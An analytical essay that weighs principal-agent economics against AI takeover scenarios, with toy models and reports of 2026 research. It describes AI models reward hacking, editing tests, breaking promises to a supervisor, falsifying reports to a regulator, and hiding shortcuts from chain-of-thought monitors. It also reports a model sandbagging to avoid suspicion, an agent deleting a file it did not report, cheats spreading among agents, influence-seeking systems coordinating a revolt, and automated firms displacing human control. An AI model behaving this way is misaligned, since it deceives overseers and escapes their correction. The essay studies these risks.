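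The standard models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if it doesn't know what the agent actually does. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which this assumption fails. Someone rewards an AI system for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking that carbon capture is the only way to do it, but a chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide and would kill everyone. The contract would reward the AI for using that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists may have given such cases little attention because the result follows immediately from assuming that the principal doesn't know all the agent's options. In the textbook case above, the employer was safe from such surprises only because the worker had two options and the employer knew both.

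It is still unclear how large the rents would be. They tend to be higher for complex and opaque tasks, which are harder to monitor. Competition tends to lower them, and AI systems are much easier to copy than trained workers. Carlier and Davidson also partly reject Armstrong's point about institutions. They argue that if people could not enforce their agreements with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. This is a good answer for agents that openly break their agreements, but not for those that only appear to keep them, which are Christiano's main worry.

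In a reply to Hanson that Carlier and Davidson obtained, Christiano says the scenario doesn't require unusual rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and humans would face a competitor for the first time. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Kulveit and colleagues' term for this is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute only if people and AI systems later fought or competed for scarce resources.

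This answer removes most of Hanson's objection, because the literature measures what agents earn and doesn't cover what they do with the money afterwards. But it also weakens the claim. Hanson had some reason to read the original essay as a prediction that people would end up worse off, since it mentions extortion and theft and says that people will get richer "for a while". The revised claim also requires AI systems that can keep what they gain. A system that its owner switches off after each task can't keep anything, unless its influence survives in some other form.

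### A model of gaming

A simple model shows when Hanson's proportion holds. Suppose an agent has k units of effort and splits them between real work, r, and gaming, g, so that r + g = k. Gaming, which AI researchers call reward hacking, is anything that raises the score without doing the intended task. The agent's reward is r + bg, where b is how much one unit of gaming adds to the score. The principal's value is r − hg, where h is the harm one unit of gaming does.

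An agent that maximises its reward puts all its effort into real work if b is below 1, and all of it into gaming if b is above 1. With k = 10 and b = 0.8, it earns a reward of 10 and delivers a value of 10 to the principal. If k doubles and b stays the same, the value also doubles, so greater ability by itself does no harm. But if the more capable agent is also better at gaming, with k = 20 and b = 1.2, it spends all 20 units of effort on gaming. If each unit of gaming reduces the principal's value by 0.5, the agent's reward is 24 and the principal's value is −10.

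| Case (h = 0.5) | Effort k | Return to gaming b | Real work r | Gaming g | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Abler agent, no better at gaming | 20 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Abler agent, better at gaming | 20 | 1.2 | 0 | 20 | 24 | −10 |
| Abler agent, only 12 units of real work available | 20 | 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 18.4 | 8 |

A principal who sees only the score would prefer the third agent to the second, because 24 is more than 20. This is a small example of the problem in Christiano's Part I. The result in the fourth case does not depend on the agent getting better at gaming. Once the agent has done all the real work that raises its score, gaming is the only use left for its spare effort, so it delivers less than the weak agent did.

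Hanson can point to the opposite case. The model assumes that every trick raises the agent's score as much as the last, which exaggerates the danger. If each new trick added less than the one before, the agent would put all further effort into real work once that added more than the next trick. Losses would then stay fixed while the value grew, which is better for the principal than Hanson's own forecast. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether agents run out of ways to cheat before they run out of honest ways to raise their score.

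Now suppose the principal catches gaming with probability p, dismisses the agent and pays it nothing. Spending all k units on gaming then earns the agent (1 − p)bk on average, while honest work earns k, so the agent gains from gaming only if (1 − p)b is greater than 1. At b = 1.2, a detection rate of just over one in six is enough to keep the agent honest, and the value rises from −10 to 20. At b = 3 the principal has to catch more than two thirds of gaming, and at b = 10 more than 90%. Even an agent that games regardless does limited harm if the principal catches it early, because dismissing it brings the value back to zero.

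The standard models predict only mild harm because a principal who knows what the agent can do will never accept an arrangement that is worse than hiring nobody. Greater capability could raise both k and b, and it could lower p if abler agents hide their gaming better. But principals can also use AI to monitor agents, which raises p. Hanson's optimism requires detection to keep up with the returns to gaming, which the economics of delegation does not guarantee.

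### Serving the user or the grader

Researchers can study this directly in AI systems, because developers train them on scores. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what users want and one that tries to score highly will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

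Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and manuals about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. To the extent that both copies do what they believe the grader likes, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

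Most of the tests used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of an open model, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then studied four stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices among users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient to authority.

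Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and finishing a coding task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

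The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

These numbers fit neither a simple version of Hanson's claim nor a simple version of Christiano's. The late model broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but more than twice as many when it believed that the grader rewarded results by any means. Losses depended on what the model believed the grader rewarded, and more training made that dependence much stronger rather than steadily increasing losses. A more capable agent may well serve a principal better if the principal's measure is sound, but a faulty measure does far more harm with such an agent.

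Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made the models attend more to graders in general.

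The evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable. During the run, o3 became more capable and more attentive to the grader at the same time, so the run can't show that capability was the cause. Most of the tests measured whose preference the model followed on matters such as quotation marks, where the choice doesn't leave any user worse off.

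### When cheating goes quiet

Developers often catch reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google found that training can make this supervision less useful. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released, including Argon.

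During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

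If the telltale features track the number of shortcuts, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while disclosed ones fell by about a tenth. A supervisor who relied on the model's disclosures would have thought its behaviour was improving.

In the effort model, suppose a supervisor catches every shortcut the AI mentions and no others. Detection then falls from about 89% to 64%, and gaming becomes worthwhile when one unit of it earns 2.7 times as much as real work, instead of 8.9 times. This is a problem for Hanson on his own terms because, according to the literature, hidden actions are among the things that make agents expensive. Here the training itself increased the share of bad behaviour that was hidden.

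Google at least has a comparison run to learn from. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and did not notice for a long time. It is harder to establish whether those models learned not to disclose shortcuts, because there was no matching run for comparison.

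### More capable models that cheat less

The best evidence for Hanson's view comes from the newest models. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR, whose result Højmark and colleagues cite, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable, but according to OpenAI's safety overview it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. At that rate Astra could do about twice as much work as Sol for the same number of flags, which is better than proportional.

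Independent tests support the same conclusion. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Differences this large between developers suggest that how a company trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

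These results may make the models look better than they are, because a reward-seeking model has reason to behave well when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, the technical report published with a release, that awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show. Højmark and colleagues found an example in GPT-5.5, which recognised that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test and gave the user's preferred answer. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

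Nobody has shown that the newer models cheat more when they think nobody is looking, so it would be wrong to dismiss the improvement on these grounds. But all these tests require someone to be able to tell afterwards what counted as cheating. That is easy with a deleted file or an edited test, but much harder in Christiano's original example, where Bob and everyone else may never find out whether an AI adviser helped him decide how to vote or merely made him feel sure of his choice.

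## How many separate AI systems could fail together

AI systems with different owners can fail together if they share a cause of failure. Such failures are called correlated. Hanson expects rival AIs to check one another, and he says that a venture that suffers a coup will be only a small part of the world. Both expectations assume that when one system goes wrong, most of the others still work. Someone who asks other AI systems whether an AI adviser is helping relies on a similar assumption.

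### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose ten companies each run an AI system that fails in 5% of trials. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same trial is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose that four of the five percentage points come from one flaw that all ten systems share. Whenever something triggers that flaw, all ten fail together, which happens in about one trial in 25. Each system still fails in 5% of trials, so a buyer who tested only one of them would notice no difference.

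| Outcome of a trial | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No system fails | 60% | 86% |
| Some fail, but not all | 40% | 10% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 25 |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hanson expects harms to appear early and small, but the second row shows that a shared flaw makes that less likely. When systems fail independently, people see a partial failure in 40% of trials, which gives them many chances to learn. Partial failures are much rarer with the shared flaw, and every system fails in about 30% of the trials that have any failure. Adding more systems with the same flaw doesn't help, because a hundred of them would still all fail together in 4% of trials.

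A shared flaw also makes AI systems less able to catch each other's errors. If two systems each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in only 0.25% of cases, so one system reviewing the other's work would catch 95% of its errors. If a shared flaw makes both err together in about 4% of cases, the reviewer would catch only about a fifth of the errors.

### Few models behind many products

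Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would mostly be alike, including in how well aligned they are. His main reason is the cost of training. Training a powerful model takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can cheaply run many copies, and most organisations will pay to use one instead of training their own. Some will still want a competing model, such as a government that doesn't trust a foreign one, but a failed training run is so expensive that they will probably copy a method that has already worked. Once AI systems help to build their successors, they may also pass on their alignment, good or bad. Hubinger expects smaller and more reckless developers to build advanced AI eventually, but only when their systems are too far behind the best ones to pose an existential risk.

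All this could happen in a slow transition with many powerful actors, which Hubinger called quite plausible. The alignment of the first advanced system would then matter almost as much as in a local takeoff, because most later systems would resemble it. People would probably not have aligned AI systems to help them against misaligned ones, since either nearly all systems would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned.

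A critic replied that similar algorithms don't imply similar alignment. The critic expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, the further training companies do on their own data to adapt a model to their tasks. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

The evidence from 2026 fits neither view perfectly. Gray Swan's tests showed that different developers' models cheat at very different rates, which is hard to reconcile with all AI systems being about equally aligned. But most companies that use AI don't train their own models, so a thousand businesses may depend on the alignment work of three or four developers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns organisations about a version of this problem. When several AI agents agree because they run on the same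 model, a person watching them takes the agreement as corroboration, even if the agents are all wrong in the same way.

### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from several developers should help if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

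Some of the models were closely related, such as two of Meta's Llama models, which gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

Kim and colleagues found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. Even after allowing for both factors, more accurate models had more similar errors. If that pattern continues, rival systems will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to several systems.

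Voting among models does little to correct the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

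Kim and colleagues also examined how correlated judgements could affect job seekers. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that is reasonable, since a weak applicant may deserve 20 rejections, but the 20 firms' decisions were far from independent.

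Exam questions probably exaggerate how often separate models make the same errors. Question writers choose wrong answers that look right, so many models that have nothing else in common could pick the same one. If the answer key contains mistakes, models that agree on the right answer also count as wrong together. The tests are still evidence that separate systems share errors, which is enough to make one system less reliable as a check on another. They don't suggest that the models had a common aim, let alone that they would revolt together.

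### What distillation passes on

Distillation can make models alike. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to copy the teacher's abilities cheaply. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits that seem to be absent from the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure for a new test on three small open models:

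1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, or to admire a particular actor or politician.
2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or a chess game.
3. They remove any output that refers to the trait, even subtly.
4. They train a student on what remains, starting from the same original model as the teacher.

They also train a control student on outputs from a model that never received the instruction. If the first student favours owls more than the control does, the preference must have come through the numbers or the chess moves.

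A student model picks up its teacher's traits most reliably when both come from the same parent model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). More recent work has found that traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects. A company that distils from an unrelated rival's model therefore has some protection, but one that fine-tunes a popular model on the outputs of a close relative has much less. Reading through the training data may not reveal the problem. The same process that passes on a harmless trait, such as a fondness for owls, could also pass on a harmful one.

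### Training that rewards the same habits

Systems can also become alike without copying from one another if different developers' training favours the same habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for studying this by measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

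The basic idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the attempt's reward, and a bar marks an average. The trait spreads whenever attempts that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. The paper's experiments on small language models confirmed this. The researchers based reward only on the quality of an answer, but made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that none of the attempts showed could not spread.

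Suppose 20% of a model's attempts involve thinking about what the grader wants, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each kind of attempt grows each round in proportion to its success rate, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. For example, over twenty rounds of training, a trick suited to one kind of task might gain 20% on ordinary attempts each time that task comes up, while a general habit of pleasing the grader gains 10% every round. With only one kind of task, the trick grows 38-fold and the habit less than sevenfold. With ten kinds of task and two rounds of each, each trick grows by only 44%, while the habit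 still grows almost sevenfold. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a more careful toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare.

Rival companies could independently produce reward-seeking models because they all train on a wide range of tasks. The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training went on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. One replication on one model, done during a training course, can't settle the matter, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking and that developers who train differently may get different results.

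### Cheating that spreads between agents

The channels described so far operate before anyone uses a model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one that operates afterwards, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the test.

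Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of one another's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents with an empty record received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

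Punishing a cheat after it had been accepted only partly prevented copying. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations, which are probably both partly right. An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that the team tolerates cheating, and it gives them working code that they might not have found themselves.

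To test whether cheating could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No work in these networks was labelled as accepted, so the cheating could spread without approval.

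The spread had limits. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents in the study were copies of a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the high rates mainly reflect many copies of a susceptible model working together.

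The same process occurred at Google DeepMind without a planted cheater. A hundred agents were trying to prove mathematical theorems, using software that checks each proof automatically. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the group had solved 37 problems honestly before this, and that the exploit helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

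### Influence-seeking systems

An agent can copy a cheat with no goal beyond a passing mark. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a more dangerous trait, influence-seeking. A system with this trait behaves well to gain influence, and only for as long as that works.

Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because good scores lead people to use and trust a system. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce one. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, while few match what its developers intended, which makes influence-seekers more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goal before the model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking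 systems would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Influence-seeking AI systems would be difficult to remove. If people give more influence to systems that seem honest, influence-seeking systems do best by seeming honest. To catch one, an overseer has to understand something the system doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink people, the overseers have to be AI systems too, and they can also gain influence by seeming honest.

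At first, influence-seeking AI systems are useful: they earn money for their owners and give policy advice that people want more of. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when someone tries to switch it off. People would probably understand the danger in general terms but find it hard to measure and expensive to fix, so they might wait for a clear warning. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one they could learn from.

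Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking AI system then has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. The collapse could also happen quietly. Military leaders might issue an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

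This story combines two kinds of failure. Systems with no hidden aims could cause the cascade simply because they all perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, and the measurements of correlated errors make that fairly believable. People usually rebuild after a disaster, but in Christiano's version they can't, because the influence-seekers remain and are too sophisticated to remove. This second failure requires systems that seek influence and act on that aim at the same moment, and neither shared errors nor copied cheats are direct evidence for it.

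### From a common error to a common plan

An economist can answer that AI systems may make the same mistake without working together. Fifteen models that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law have no stake in one another's success. If one system tries to seize something, its rivals and their owners stand to lose, and whoever exposes it may win its customers. Plots also get harder to organise as they grow, because each new member could expose the others.

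A small calculation shows how strong this obstacle is. Suppose an influence-seeker's influence is worth 1 if it keeps behaving well, 5 if it rebels and enough others join, and 0 if it rebels and too few join, because people shut it down. It should rebel only if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is above one in five. In ordinary times that chance should be close to zero, because influence-seekers that hide their aims from people are usually hiding them from one another as well.

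Christiano's shock removes part of this obstacle. Every system can see a war or a collapsing power grid at the same time, and the damage reduces how many systems must act to make recovery impossible. Each can then conclude, without communicating, that the others are about to act. Bank runs happen in much the same way. Depositors can empty a bank without conspiring if they have a public reason to expect that others will withdraw their money.

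Separate AI systems could be more likely to fail together if they are similar. If each of a hundred unrelated systems has a 95% chance of keeping a plot secret, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6%. If they are copies of one model and react identically, the chance is 95%. Hubinger expected similar systems to coordinate easily for this kind of reason, and to wait until they could all defect at once. His critic objected that people are also built alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems might each want resources for themselves. The critic also expected clumsier systems to attempt deception and get caught, perhaps during training, well before any could coordinate a revolt, which would give people the warning that Hubinger feared they would miss.

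The systems' goals matter as much as their similarity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares models that seek reward for its own sake with "schemers", which seek it only because it serves some long-term goal. A schemer also has to work out when to stop seeking reward, and that reasoning may fade because the schemer never uses it in training. This would favour plain reward-seekers, which have little reason to join a revolt unless it improves their scores. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as somewhat incoherent but increasingly of this reward-seeking kind. Redwood still takes the danger from such models seriously, and a revolt might well improve a model's scores if it gave the model control of the grading.

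Some recent incidents do involve joint action. Gradient Institute reports that in the past few months, AI agents inside leading laboratories found one another and began working together unprompted, although each was meant to work alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that shared exploits through a message board, and finds no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. It cautions that these agents probably wouldn't have discovered the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted agents inclined to cheat more than it led others to start. The agents were also cooperating to do well on their tasks, not to take control from people. Still, the incidents show that separate agents can start to cooperate without permission, which the measurements of correlated errors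 could not show.

### How well rivals check one another

AI systems already check one another, and how well they do so depends on what they are looking for. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat because the code broke a clear rule. Reviewers do worse when nobody has written down the right answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The bias was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

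Commercial rivalry is similarly poor at exposing flaws that competing models share. A company gains from exposing a flaw that only its competitor's model has. If its own model has the same flaw, publicity would hurt both companies, and its AI reviewers are less likely to notice the flaw.

Honest agents can still help. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. But timing mattered in another experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet approved the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

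At DeepMind, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak, more than the 14% that cheated. They audited the fake proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, much as Hanson would hope. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody had given them a way to reject a proof that the grader had accepted.

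## How competition could remove human control

People could also lose control through ordinary competition between firms, even if no AI system cheats or plots with another. A firm that lets software make its decisions may grow faster than one whose managers still check them. If enough firms do the same, the economy could end up running without people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which this happens.

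### The production web

In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow, communications and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff and settle disputes without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at all levels, sometimes including chief executives, while firms that keep people in charge fall behind.

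Automated firms negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a self-sufficient network that Critch calls the production web. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

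At first people have little reason to object, because the web of firms sells them plenty of very cheap goods. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to trace payments. The courts can't do much either, since competition law is concerned with harm to consumers and these firms make consumers better off. Even the firms' own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content.

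By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they make goes to people. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

### The same ending with different actors

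Critch then tells three more versions of the story, which also end with human extinction. In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract the web, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. The fourth version is much faster and begins with free bargaining software. Within a year, robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and few people want to interfere.

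Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends to reach the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who gets distracted soon catches up, and people at the front and back can swap places without changing the group's course.

In Critch's production web scenario, competition to produce more keeps firms automating. If one firm's owners insist on careful human review, they lose contracts to faster rivals, who take over that firm's part of the web. Aligning one firm's software or shutting that firm down changes who does the work, but the economy keeps automating. Critch compares this to a group going to a restaurant, where it is sometimes easier to persuade everyone not to go than to persuade one person to leave the group. He thinks the same may be true of firms, so people may need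 to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them as well as build AI systems that strongly prefer human survival.

In the discussion below the post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that rival societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

### How fast the faster firms win

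How long this would take depends on how much human oversight slows a firm down. Imagine that firms with oversight start with 90% of the economy and firms without it start with 10%, and that the second group's growth rate is higher by g. After t years, the size of the second group relative to the first is

R(t) = (1/9) × e^(gt)

The two groups become equal when R reaches 1, which takes ln 9 ÷ g years, or about 2.2 ÷ g. That is about 110 years if the gap, g, is 2 percentage points a year, and about 11 years if it is 20 points.

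| Growth gap per year | Years until the groups are equal | Share without oversight after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 110 | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| 5 points | 44 | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| 20 points | 11 | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If unsupervised firms grew 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy, their share of it would rise from a tenth to nearly half in ten years. Governments would have generations to respond if the gap were only 2 points.

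If a rule imposes the same oversight on every firm, both groups grow at the same rate, and the split stays at 90 to 10 for as long as the rule holds. If oversight lowers growth by 2 percentage points a year, the whole economy is about 39% smaller after 25 years than it would have been without oversight. A rule with exceptions mostly delays the shift to firms without oversight. If firms with only 1% of the economy are exempt and grow 20 percentage points faster, they are as large as all the others combined after 23 years.

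The advantage of skipping human review may also grow as machines improve. When a job takes nine days of work and one day of human review, a firm that skips the review is only 11% faster. If machines cut the work to one day, skipping the review makes the firm twice as fast. If they cut it to a tenth of a day, the firm is eleven times as fast, because review accounts for most of the time. Firms can reduce the delay by reviewing only a sample of decisions or by using other AI systems as reviewers, although those systems may make the same errors they are supposed to catch.

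Oversight can also help a firm compete. If unsupervised firms grow by 5% a year but lose 3% of their value each year to disasters that a human reviewer would have prevented, supervised firms growing by 3% a year will outgrow them. One reviewer of Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against firms they dislike. Both would slow the loss of human oversight, but imitation would speed it up, because a board that sees an unsupervised rival growing faster can drop oversight at its own firm long before the rival outgrows it.

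Critch doesn't estimate the gap, and the evidence from 2026 is indirect. The rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads shows how quickly a company in a close race can hand over work, but people still supervised that work, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic stopped checking. Redwood Research reported that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning and took a long time to notice. That fits Critch's account a little better, though the cause might have been either haste or an ordinary mistake. Neither example is a clear case of a company cutting human review because a rival had done so. Outside the AI industry, the pressure is probably still weak, since most companies in McKinsey's survey hadn't yet reported any effect of AI on their profits.

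### Wild evolution or breeding

Competition could also change what AI systems are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competitive pressure on companies and armed forces will produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Hendrycks's lecture slides (2024) summarise the argument that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will tend to be selfish, in the sense of favouring themselves and systems related to them.

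Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection. It happens in any population whose members vary, whose differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and whose offspring resemble their parents. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions. Developers build many different models, users keep some and abandon others, and the features of successful models reappear in later ones.

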